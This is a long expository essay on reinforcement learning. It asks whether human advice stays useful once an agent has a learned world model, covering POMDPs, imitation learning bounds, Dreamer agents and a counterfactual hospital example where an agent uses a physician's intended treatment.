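# When learning agents need human advice, and when a learned world model can replace it

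## Learning agents, world models and what a human can tell them

In artificial intelligence, a learning agent is a program that chooses actions and uses their results to choose better ones later. People usually help it by showing it what to do or correcting its mistakes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that studies such agents, disagree about how long that help stays useful. Suppose, for example, that a hospital physician sees the same patients at regular visits, measures the level of a steroid hormone, decides each time whether to give a drug, and records how healthy the patient is afterwards. Suppose also that an agent has learned everything these records can teach about the treatment. The hospital must decide whether to let the agent treat patients alone or have it keep asking the physicians what they would do at each visit.

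Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) simulated such a hospital in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* They argue that people can still be useful after supplying the data for the agent's model if a physician's decision reflects something about the patient that the agent cannot see. They read much of the earlier work as implying that people have no further value at that point. Judging between the two positions requires a fairly precise account of what the agent has learned and what the physicians could still add.

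### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states S, the situations the world can be in; a set of actions A; a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. For the hospital's agent, the state is the hormone level, the actions are to give the drug or withhold it, and the reward is the health score. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

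A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. A drug given today affects later visits too, so the agent should judge a policy by the whole stream of rewards that follows. The usual measure is the expected discounted sum

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a healthy result ten visits away counts about a third as much as one today. Kaelbling and colleagues point out another reading of the same sum: it is what the agent would collect on average, without discounting, if every step carried a probability 1 − γ of being the last.

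The value V(s) of following a policy π from state s then obeys a recursion,

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

with the sum running over all next states s′. In words, it is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the patient ends up. An agent that has T and R can find the best policy by calculation alone. It sets every value to zero, recomputes each one on the assumption that it takes the best available action, and repeats until the numbers stop moving. No further experience enters the calculation, and no physician. So if the hospital's problem really were an MDP, and the agent had T and R right, it could stop asking. But the definition of an MDP grants the agent perfect sight of the state, and that is a lot to grant.

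The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops this assumption. It adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent receives o but not s′. In the hospital, the agent observes the hormone level. The patient's mood and money troubles may affect recovery just as much. If the agent has no access to them, they are hidden state, meaning facts that affect the outcome and that the agent does not observe, though a person may. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, count most realistic environments as partially observable.

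### What the agent can work out from its own past

An agent that cannot see the state can still estimate it. Its belief state b gives a probability b(s) to every state the world might be in. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b).

The sum over all earlier states s gives the probability that the action led to each new state. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that were more likely to produce the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

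Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four squares. Square 3 is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start in 1, 2 or 4, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east, knowing that one move in ten goes the wrong way and that a move into the end wall leaves it where it was. It does not see the goal. It would very probably have reached the goal from square 2, so it is unlikely to have started there, and its belief becomes (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second move east with still no goal in sight, its belief is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, even though all the squares it has seen look the same.

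Once the agent has computed its belief correctly, it can discard the rest of its history. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. In *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026), any two histories that produce the same belief lead to the same predictions about future states, observations and costs, whatever the agent does next. The agent can therefore treat the POMDP as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. In practice, exact beliefs often require too much computation. As Vernade and colleagues explain, reinforcement learning systems more commonly feed the history into some form of memory, such as a recurrent neural network, which they train together with the policy.

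The result covers only the agent's own past actions and observations. Suppose a bystander in the corridor can read a number painted on the wall and calls out "square 2". The agent had given that square a probability of 0.164. It should now raise that probability, even though its arithmetic and its map of the corridor were correct.

### World models

The agent's map of the corridor is a simple world model, meaning a learned or given account of how states change and what rewards follow from each action. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the term to a 2018 proposal by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it to mean a learned simulator that an agent could plan in. The paper also describes how the term later widened to cover generators of video and interactive scenes. The narrower sense is the relevant one here. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the core of a world model as predicting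 the next state from the current state and an action, and judges a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible.

Such a model may hold three things: the dynamics (the function T), the rewards (the function R), and the range of tasks the agent is likely to meet. An agent can have excellent dynamics and poor rewards. For example, it may predict exactly what a drug will do but not whether the patient would want that. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) includes all three. The range of tasks matters more for a general-purpose agent than for one with a single job.

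The remaining part is a model of the person, which gives the probability that this physician recommends each treatment in each state, including the states that only the physician can see. Without it, the agent cannot interpret an answer. Suppose half of all patients are under severe stress, the agent cannot tell which, and the physician recommends the drug for 80% of the stressed patients and 20% of the others. If the physician recommends the drug for a patient, the agent should raise its probability that the patient is stressed from 0.5 to 0.8. If the physician recommended the drug equally often to both groups, the probability would stay at 0.5. Zhang and Bareinboim treat advice this way, as another observation in the belief update. When people say that an agent has "a correct world model", they usually mean the dynamics and rewards, so it is worth checking whether the model also includes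 the person.

### Three ways to learn

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rewards, by trial and error. A model-based agent estimates the dynamics and plans with them, while a model-free one learns directly which actions pay off. Vernade and colleagues note that the distinction is not sharp, since many model-free agents store past transitions and replay them, which amounts to a crude model. The agent may experiment in the world itself (online learning) or work from data that somebody else's decisions produced (offline learning), as the hospital's agent does. An online agent has to try uncertain actions to learn about them, and some turn out badly. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best one, added up over the period of learning. It grows quickly when actions take a lot of time or resources. In machine-learning engineering, one of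 Yang's cases, a single action can mean training a model for days.

In imitation learning, an agent learns from a record of what a person did and doesn't need to know the reward. Behavioural cloning, the direct method, fits a policy that reproduces the person's action in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers which rewards would explain the person's behaviour and then pursues those rewards. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) covers both methods and describes conditions under which an agent that infers rewards can do better than the expert it learned from. Yang observes that agents trained purely by imitation often fail in situations unlike the demonstrated ones, and that expert demonstrations usually cost more to collect than data on outcomes.

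In interactive learning, a person is present while the agent practises. The person may add to or replace the rewards, comment on particular actions, or intervene. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the person formally as a function that takes inputs such as the history so far and the agent's proposed action, and returns either that action or a different one. In their example, a robot learns household chores while engineers adjust its rewards and intervene before it breaks something.

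### Advice, during training and after it

Advice here means anything a person tells or shows an agent about what to do. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted the forms of feedback by the person's intention. People evaluate, with a thumbs-down, a score, or a preference between two attempts. They instruct, by demonstrating a task, correcting an attempt or naming the action to take. They describe, by giving rules, constraints or intermediate goals ("these wooden surfaces always need the special cleaner"). They also give feedback unintentionally, as when an owner grimaces at what a robot is doing to the furniture. As *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines them, a correction, unlike a demonstration, needs an imperfect attempt to improve on.

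For the hospital's decision, the form of the advice matters less than how the agent uses it. Suppose a person tells the agent, "I would give this patient the drug." If the agent stores this as one more example, adjusts its policy, and afterwards treats patients from its own observations, it is training-time advice, and the person can leave when training ends. If the agent uses it as an input when choosing this patient's treatment, and asks again for the next patient, it is decision-time advice, and the agent will keep needing it however much it learns. Advice given in real time can still be training-time advice, as when a trainer comments on a robot's every move but the finished robot works alone.

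### When advice is worth asking for

Decision-time advice takes up a physician's attention at every visit, so the hospital needs to measure its value. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better the agent can expect to do if it learns a fact before acting than if it acts without it. Half the patients in the earlier example are under severe stress. The drug gives a stressed patient a 0.9 chance of recovery and any other patient a 0.2 chance, while every patient has a 0.5 chance without it.

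An agent that doesn't know who is stressed gives everyone the drug, for an expected result of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If it knows who is stressed, it gives the drug only to them, and the expected result rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

The information is worth 0.15. Now suppose that untreated patients have only a 0.1 chance of recovering. The drug is then the better choice for both groups, so the agent gives it to everyone whatever it is told. The same information is now worth nothing, because information has value only if it can change the chosen action.

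Advice can be informative and still worthless. In the first example, if the physician recommends the drug for 80% of stressed patients and 20% of the others, an agent that follows the recommendation achieves an average chance of recovery of 0.63, a gain of 0.08. If the physician does only somewhat better than chance, recommending the drug for 55% of stressed patients and 45% of the others, a recommendation against the drug lowers the probability that the patient is stressed to 0.45. The drug still offers a 0.515 chance of recovery, against 0.5 without it, so the agent would give it whatever the physician recommended.

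Asking can also be one of the agent's actions. The POMDP framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, and Kaelbling and colleagues say that most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions learns something and arrives later. In a textbook example in *The Value of Information and Control*, an agent can check for smoke after a report of fire, at a penalty of 20 units. The check earns no reward in itself, but the best policy includes it because the agent can act differently depending on what it finds.

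### Four things a person may know

A person, such as a physician, may know at least four kinds of things that an agent may not, and that could change the agent's action. Each is the starting point of a different view about why advice matters.

One thing a human can tell a learning agent is how the world works, for instance that a drug takes weeks to act. This knowledge stays true, so once the agent has learned it from records or demonstrations, being told it again adds nothing. The view that advice is training data depends on this.

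A human can also tell the agent what is true right now, for example, that a patient lost her job on Monday. Past records may show how unemployment affects recovery in general, but not that this patient has just lost her job. Such facts are new with each patient, so if the agent has no other way to learn them, better training will not provide one.

A person may also know which mistakes are irreversible. This is knowledge of how the world works, but an agent that learns by trial would have to make the mistake to acquire it. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 200 for stepping into lava. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the person blocks the move and sends a penalty of at least 200 points, so the agent learns to avoid the lava without falling in. An agent might need this kind of advice only while it still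 has such mistakes to learn about.

Finally, people can tell an agent what they want. The calculations above counted recoveries, but a patient might care more about staying alert or being at home. Metz and colleagues imagine a household robot that arrives fully trained in general housework but still has to learn where its new owners like things to go. They add that in many cases a true reward function may not exist, since people's judgments can be subjective and inconsistent. An agent that is unsure of the rewards is unsure what its calculations should count. The machine in the off-switch game is in this position when it must decide whether to let a person turn it off.

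## The view that advice is training data and can be dropped once the model is learned

According to the view that advice is training data, nearly all advice teaches an agent how the world works, and the agent needs each lesson only once. Demonstrations, corrections and ratings help an agent learn faster than it would by trial and error, and the finished model contains whatever was useful in them. In the hospital, the physicians' records are no longer needed once the model is trained, and asking for more advice would take time without improving any treatment.

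A stronger form of the view holds that continuing to follow advice would limit an agent to its teachers' level. A demonstration reflects both facts about the world and the demonstrator's own choices, some of which are poor. An agent that learns the facts and then plans for itself can avoid repeating the poor choices.

### Teachers who expect to leave

Researchers built agents on this assumption long before they had good world models. In 1996 Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik let people write instructions for a game-playing agent. Their program added these to the agent's neural network, where experience could refine or override them. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent fits a model that predicts these signals and chooses the action with the highest prediction. Work on policy shaping from 2013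 treated such signals as evidence about which action is best rather than as a reward. In the same year Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor studied teaching on a budget, in which a teacher can give advice only a fixed number of times, a limit that makes sense only if the student will eventually manage alone. The teacher must choose the moments when advice helps most.

*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021) turned this view into a training procedure. The agent first learns what advice means on easy tasks, where it earns reward for following instructions such as "go left". A coach then advises it on a new, harder task. A second policy learns by behavioural cloning to take the same actions without advice, and only this policy runs after training. In a grid world, in mazes and with a simulated four-legged robot, the method needed as little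 as a twentieth of the human supervision that standard reinforcement learning did.

Watkins and colleagues also say that such coaching is useful only when the agent could infer the goal from its current observation but has not yet learned which actions lead there. The coach therefore saves the agent the work of discovering what its observations already imply.

### How demonstrations can replace exploration

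An agent that learns a world model by itself has to visit parts of the world it does not yet understand. Some algorithms with mathematical guarantees, such as E3 (2002), deliberately steer towards badly modelled states until the model is accurate, and only then pursue reward. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that nobody could run such an algorithm on the autonomous helicopters they worked with. Their first helicopter crash happened while a human pilot was exploring in much this way, moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke up in mid-air.

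They proposed starting from a demonstration instead. A teacher performs the task several times. The agent fits a model of the dynamics to the recorded data, computes the best policy for that model and tries it out. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the agent stops. If not, it adds the data from the failed attempt, refits the model and tries again. The teacher takes part only in the first step, and the agent never acts just to explore.

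Write U(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over a task of H steps, and π_T for the teacher's policy. For any tolerance α and any failure probability δ, Abbeel and Ng proved that, given enough demonstrations and test runs, the algorithm ends with probability at least 1 − δ in a policy for which

U(π) ≥ U(π_T) − α.

The numbers of demonstrations and rounds grow only polynomially in 1/α, 1/δ, H, the numbers of states and actions, and the largest possible reward.

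The proof depends on a bound on how far a flawed model can mislead. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are within ε of the truth for some set of states and actions, and that a policy strays outside this set with probability at most η in a trial. Then the model's estimate of the policy's total reward is wrong by at most

H²εR_max + ηHR_max,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step. So the model has to be accurate only where the policy goes.

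After enough demonstrations, the model is accurate in the states the teacher visits, so it estimates the value of the teacher's policy correctly. The agent chooses its own policy because the model's estimate for it is at least as high. If that policy then does worse than the teacher's, its estimate was too high, so the policy must have passed through badly modelled states. The failed trial provides data in those states. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate wherever the agent's policies lead.

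The teacher does not have to be good at the task. Abbeel and Ng note that bad demonstrations would be enough, provided they pass through the states that some good policy would visit. This fits the training-data view well, because the agent uses the demonstrations to observe the relevant part of the world and ignores the teacher's choice of actions there.

The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. For ten states, two actions, ten steps, rewards of at most 1 per step, a tolerance of 1 point and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 17 trillion demonstrations. The theorem is valuable because its proof explains why the procedure should work at all. Engineers had been using something like that procedure informally for years. The theorem's assumptions matter more than its constants. It assumes that the agent knows the reward function and sees the full state, and that the world either has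 finitely many states or has dynamics that are linear in known features of the state, with random noise. It also assumes that every trial starts afresh, so a failed trial loses reward and has no other consequence. Abbeel and Ng expected reward-seeking policies to be gentler than exploratory ones, and none of the dozens they had flown had jerked the helicopter back and forth. But the theorem does not rule out a crash, and learning in a world with traps, which are states from which no later action can recover the lost value, is a separate problem.

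### Copying, and why small errors grow

Abbeel and Ng's agent is given a reward function to maximise. But in many tasks nobody can write the reward down, and the agent has only the demonstrations to imitate. Behavioural cloning then has a problem that more demonstrations may not fix, because the agent trains on the states the expert visited. After one mistake it may be in a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another mistake.

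Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a simple calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose an agent can earn one point at each of H steps, errs with probability ε at each step, and earns nothing from its first error onward. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the agent then loses the points from the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives an expected loss of at most about H²ε, or H if that is smaller. With a 1% chance of error per step, the agent loses 0.53 points on average over 10 steps and 37 points over 100, so a task ten times as long has a loss about seventy times as large.

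Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The agent first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, while the expert says what to do in each state the agent reaches. The agent adds these answers to its data, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. Over time, the data come to include the states that the agent's own mistakes lead to.

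With DAgger, the agent's extra cost compared with the expert is at most about

uHε,

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound assumes a well-behaved (strongly convex) training loss and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uH. If the expert could put a mistake right within a few steps, u is a small number and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task. If one mistake can spoil everything that follows, u is as large as H and the bound is back at H²ε.

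Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game from a small image of the screen. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A program that learned only from a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In a Mario game, a program trained only on an expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and the demonstrations never showed Mario standing against a wall.

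The role of u can be seen in concrete problems as well as in the proof. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares several imitation methods on three small problems that differ in how quickly an expert could recover from a mistake. When recovery takes k steps, DAgger's loss is of order kHε, while behavioural cloning's can still reach H²ε. When recovery is impossible, every method's loss can reach H²ε, including that of DAgger, which can ask the expert.

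### What knowing the dynamics saves

DAgger replaces a fixed set of demonstrations with an expert who is available throughout training. A world model might do part of the expert's job, since an agent that can predict the results of its actions can work out for itself how to get back on course. Rajaraman and colleagues measured how much this helps by asking how far below the expert the agent must fall in the worst case. They studied problems with a finite number of states |S|, N demonstrations, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step that the agent never observes.

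When the learner doesn't know the dynamics, behavioural cloning of a deterministic expert falls short of the expert by at most a constant times |S|H²/N. No other method can guarantee a better rate, even one that questions the expert during N episodes of practice. DAgger's guarantee is consistent with this limit. For the same kind of problem, *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives DAgger's shortfall as u|S|H/N. In the worst case u is as large as H, and DAgger's rate is then the same as behavioural cloning's.

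If the agent knows the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states exactly, and the expert is deterministic, the shortfall drops to at most the smaller of

H√(|S|/N) and |S|H^(3/2)/N,

again up to a constant. The algorithm divides the demonstrations into two halves. In every state that appears in the first half, it copies the expert. For the other states, it uses the known dynamics to calculate where each candidate policy would lead, and picks the policy whose visits best match the frequencies in the second half. For a task of 100 steps, the second expression means that the same guarantee takes about a tenth as many demonstrations. A model that is only approximately right still helps, with an error that grows gradually as the model gets worse.

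This is probably the most direct theoretical support for the view, because knowledge of the world replaces some of the demonstrations the agent would otherwise need. But Rajaraman and colleagues prove that even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of |S|H/N. The agent does not know the reward, and a model of the dynamics cannot show what the expert is trying to achieve, so the demonstrations are the agent's only evidence of that goal.

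Later work somewhat strengthens the case that the expert can leave after giving demonstrations. In the worst-case problems above, the expert could follow a different rule at every time step, so the agent had H separate rules to learn. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) considers a deterministic expert who follows the same rule throughout, and an agent whose set of candidate policies Π includes that rule. If the agent trains on the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability, its shortfall after n demonstrations is at most of order H·log|Π|/n. This bound is linear in H even though the agent never questions the expert, and no interactive method can improve on it without further assumptions. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with other trained programs as the experts, the imitator's normalised shortfall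 did not grow with the length of the task.

Interactive methods often help in practice, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) offers one explanation. The agent's network may be too small to represent the expert's policy. If the agent can question the expert about the states it reaches itself, it only needs to represent how valuable the expert finds each state, which is often simpler. The paper reports that interaction let agents learn with fewer parameters. This is a reason to have an expert present during training, but it gives the expert no role afterwards.

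### Games that people no longer teach

The best-known example is Go, where human games were useful for starting a program's training but later proved unnecessary even for that. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves in records of strong human players. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned from only the rules and games against itself, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. MuZero (2019) wasn't given the rules. It planned using a model it had learned from play, and equalled its predecessor at Go.

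Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated world, where a player who wants a diamond must first gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get one. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an agent called Dreamer learned a world model from its own play and trained its policy on sequences that the model generated. Dreamer was the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch with no human data, and every Dreamer agent in the experiment found one within 100 million steps in the game.

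A robot cannot easily practise for 100 million steps. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore had Dreamer 4 learn instead from a fixed set of human recordings, without playing the game. The recordings covered 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and included their mouse and keyboard actions and notes of events such as obtaining an item. The agent first learned to predict the video, then to predict the players' actions and rewards, and then improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the model.

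Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from a large pretrained vision-language model and only copied the players made the pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which learned by copying from 270,000 hours of online video, rarely got beyond making sticks. So practice inside a learned model improved considerably on copying the same recordings, although finding a diamond in 0.7% of episodes is still far below human play.

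Although Dreamer 4 learns without interacting with the game, people supply the recordings, the event notes that define the rewards, and a fixed list of intermediate tasks that directs the agent towards diamonds while it plays. The list is advice at run time, but people wrote it in advance and it takes no account of what is happening in a particular game, so it could just as well be part of the program. Hafner and colleagues also found that with recorded actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of footage, the model achieved most of the accuracy it had with actions for all of them. So for learning the dynamics, people mainly supplied examples of what the world looks like.

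### Nine minutes of demonstration

Staley, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Centric Human Demonstrations Train World Models*, tested how little human help can be enough. They let a person steer a version of the 2023 Dreamer agent with a game controller for a few episodes early in training. They added these recordings to the world model's training data and trained the policy only on what the model generated. In one task, PinPad5, the agent had to step on five coloured pads in the right order to receive any reward.

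With nine to eighteen minutes of demonstrations, the agent reached half of the maximum reward after about 60,000 steps on average. Dreamer alone needed about 400,000, the full length of the experiment, and only three of its ten runs reached that level. In a maze that tests memory, the agent with demonstrations learned about four times as fast. The demonstrations were enough to show the model where the reward was, but far too few to teach a policy, and an agent that only copied them never earned any reward in PinPad5.

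More advice soon stopped helping. In PinPad5, agents given about three minutes of demonstrations averaged a reward of 140, those given nine minutes averaged 172, and those given eighteen averaged 170. This levelling-off is to be expected if advice is training data. However, the researchers gave the demonstrations themselves and both tasks were simulated, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long an ordinary user would need.

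### Recovering without a teacher

DAgger has an expert demonstrate how to recover from mistakes. Recent work in robot learning tries to get the same result with a world model. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) presents an agent that uses a learned model to search for actions, so that it can recover from its errors without further human corrections.

A learned model can replace advice only if it is accurate in the states that mistakes lead to, and demonstrations seldom cover those states. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes an agent that collects the missing data itself. It explores states near the demonstrated ones when it predicts that it can return from them to the expert's path, and it avoids states that are merely unfamiliar. Its predictions closely matched whether it did return. Without them, an agent that sought out anything uncertain could still learn well at first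 but did worse later, most clearly in making a simulated figure run and in steering through a maze. The original agent learns to recover by practice, which is useful here because many mistakes near the expert's path can be corrected.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have applied the same idea to agents built on large language models, which act by writing commands and reading the replies. Developers often train such agents on expert trajectories. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) instead trains them to predict the results of their actions. The agent acts in its environment, records what happens, and learns to predict the next observation from the history and the action. It earns a reward of 1 if its prediction is close in meaning to the real observation and 0 otherwise. This phase uses no demonstrations and no feedback on whether the agent has completed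 a task.

On ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 13.0% of the tasks before training. Learning a world model through prediction practice alone raised this to 32.6%, and further training with a reward for completing tasks raised it to 87.9%. Training with the task reward alone reached 81.0%. Three methods that used expert trajectories, one of them with added explanations from a stronger language model, also scored lower than the world model and reward combined, at 82.5% to 83.3%.

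The gap between 32.6% and 87.9% is as informative as the win. An agent that can predict what will happen still needs to learn which outcomes count as success, and in this experiment it learned that from the task reward. Experts in the field must design such rewards carefully. The method therefore shifts human effort from giving demonstrations to defining success, which may offset some of the effort saved.

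On a second benchmark, τ²-Bench, the agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. The new method scored 43.7%, the same as plain imitation of experts and slightly below the best expert-based method, which scored 45.0%. The agent did not need expert demonstrations of customer service, but it still needed the customer to explain each problem.

### The conditions behind these successes

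In all of these cases, someone had set the goal before the agent was left to work alone. The rules of Go determine who wins, and the goal in Minecraft was to obtain a diamond. In the imitation problems of Rajaraman and colleagues, the agent did not receive a reward, but the expert pursued the same one throughout. If users changed their minds after training, the agent would have learned the wrong goal, however accurate its model of the environment.

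Mistakes also had few lasting consequences. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle. Minecraft episodes began again in a new world. In Abbeel and Ng's proof, the agent can fail repeatedly and learn from each failure. Learning from a fixed set of recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, avoids accidents during training, but the finished agent can still have them.

Finally, the agents could observe what mattered or remember having observed it. Go players and Go programs see the same board. Staley and colleagues' demonstrators watched the same small image that the agent received, so their actions could not depend on anything hidden from it. In the maze, the agent and the person at the controls both saw only what was in front of the agent, and both could remember what they had seen earlier. Under this condition, advice provably adds nothing to a correct model. The Mario experiment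 above did not meet the condition, because its expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. DAgger still worked well there, but imitation can fail badly when the expert sees more than the agent does.

The hospital meets the first condition if everyone accepts the health score as the measure of success. It may not meet the second, since a patient cannot restart the treatment from the first visit. It does not meet the third if physicians consider a patient's mood or money troubles when making decisions while the agent sees only a hormone level.

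## The view that advice reveals what the agent cannot observe

According to the view that advice reveals hidden facts, the hospital's agent should keep asking physicians what they would do even after it has learned all it can from the records, because the physicians' decisions reflect each patient's mood and money troubles.

Zhang and Bareinboim worked out the most exact version of this view. In their model, the person and the agent have the same reward function and dynamics, and differ only in what they observe. This rules out the other reasons for asking for advice. The physician has nothing to teach the agent about how the drug works, and both want the patient to be healthy. If advice still improves the agent's decisions, it must be because the physician sees something the agent doesn't.

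### Two agents and three averages

Zhang and Bareinboim compare two agents. The autonomous agent, which they call the experimental agent, chooses each action based on the states it has observed and the actions it has taken. The counterfactual agent has this history too, but at every visit it also learns what the physician intends to do before anyone treats the patient. It then chooses its own action, which may differ from the physician's.

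Write x′ for the action the physician intends and x for the action the agent takes. To choose well, the counterfactual agent needs to know, for each possible x,

E[Y_x | s, x′],

which is the average reward Y that action x would bring in state s, among the cases in which the physician was about to do x′. It is a counterfactual quantity because x and x′ can differ. For example, it covers patients who were about to get the drug, and gives their average health if the agent withholds it.

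Two other averages look similar. Hospital records give E[Y | s, x], the average result among patients in state s whom the physicians chose to treat with x. A randomised trial gives E[Y_x | s], the average result if everybody in state s received x, whatever the physicians would have chosen. The three averages can all differ if a hidden fact, called a confounder, influences both the physician's decision and the patient's health.

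### A physician who does worse than a coin toss

In the simulated hospital, the patient's hormone level is low or high, her mood is good or bad, and she is wealthy or poor. Mood and money are independent of each other, each has a 50% chance of being bad, and both change at random between visits. When the hormone level is low, the physician gives the drug if exactly one of the two is bad. Zhang and Bareinboim assign these chances of a good result to patients with a low hormone level:

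| Mood | Money | Physician's choice | Good result with the drug | Good result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Wealthy | Withhold | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Good | Poor | Give | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Bad | Wealthy | Give | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Bad | Poor | Withhold | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The physician chooses the worse treatment in every row, so following the physician gives an average chance of 0.25. An agent that sees only the hormone level has to average over all four rows. Its average is 0.55 with or without the drug, so it has no reason to prefer either option.

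Now suppose the agent learns that the physician is about to give the drug. The patient must then belong to one of the two middle rows, where withholding the drug gives an average chance of 0.85. If the physician is about to withhold the drug, the patient belongs to the first or last row, where the average chance with the drug is also 0.85. The best policy is therefore to do the opposite of what the physician intends. When the hormone level is high, the average chance is 0.45 if the agent ignores the physician, 0.15 if it follows the physician and 0.75 if it does the opposite.

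The agent learns from the physician's answer whether two facts about the patient match (her mood and whether she is poor), but not what either fact is. That is enough here, because an agent that could see both facts would make the same choices.

Neither the records alone nor a trial alone would show this. Among patients with a low hormone level, the records show a 25% success rate with or without the drug, while a randomised trial shows 55% for both. Behavioural cloning from the hormone level alone would learn to give the drug to a random half of these patients, so it would also reach 55%, more than double the success rate of the physician it copied.

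Zhang and Bareinboim simulated the hospital over many episodes with a discount factor of 0.99, and gave the planning agents all the probabilities in advance. The physician earned a total reward of 4,649, random treatment 12,147, the autonomous agent 12,162, and the counterfactual agent 19,650.

They also tried an autonomous agent that planned with a POMDP, keeping a belief state about the patient's mood and money. It earned 12,164, again no better than chance. In this hospital, a patient's past mood and money don't predict her present ones, so the agent's belief returns to 50–50 at every visit. If bad moods lasted for months, the agent might be able to infer them from earlier results and might not need the physician.

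The autonomous agent can still influence the hormone level, which depends on the previous treatment. Patients do slightly better when the level is low, and the agent can keep it low more often by giving the drug only when it is high. The transition probabilities imply that this raises the long-run chance of a good result from 0.523, under random treatment, to 0.539. Reversing the physician's decisions raises it to 0.823.

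The size of this gain does not indicate what to expect in real hospitals, because Zhang and Bareinboim chose the numbers so that the two treatments are equally good on average and the physician is wrong in every situation. The example does show that bad advice can be informative, and that an agent with the right dynamics and rewards can still need it. Experiments with real experts are needed to find out how often their decisions contain usable information.

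### Why listening cannot hurt, and when it cannot help

The general results need none of these numbers. Write V*_exp for the value of the best autonomous policy and V*_ctf for the value of the best counterfactual policy. Corollary 6 in Zhang and Bareinboim's paper is that, in every environment their model covers,

V*_exp ≤ V*_ctf.

The proof is that the counterfactual agent has all the autonomous agent's information, plus the advice. It could ignore the advice and copy the best autonomous policy, so its own best policy cannot be worse.

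The corollary applies only to an agent that uses advice optimally. In the hospital example, an agent that wrongly assumed the physician was competent would follow the advice, and its patients' chances would fall from 0.55 to 0.25. The inequality also omits the cost of advice, such as the physician's time.

By Theorem 7, the two values are equal, and advice adds nothing, if the person's decision depends only on things the agent observes. Suppose the physician looked only at the hormone level, and perhaps tossed a coin in doubtful cases. The agent could then program an artificial physician that decides in the same way and consult that instead. Its answers would be just as informative as the real physician's, so for any policy that consults the real physician, there is an equally good one that doesn't.

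This theorem is the best defence of the view that advice is training data. It also shows that the two views disagree about whether the person's decisions depend on anything the agent cannot see.

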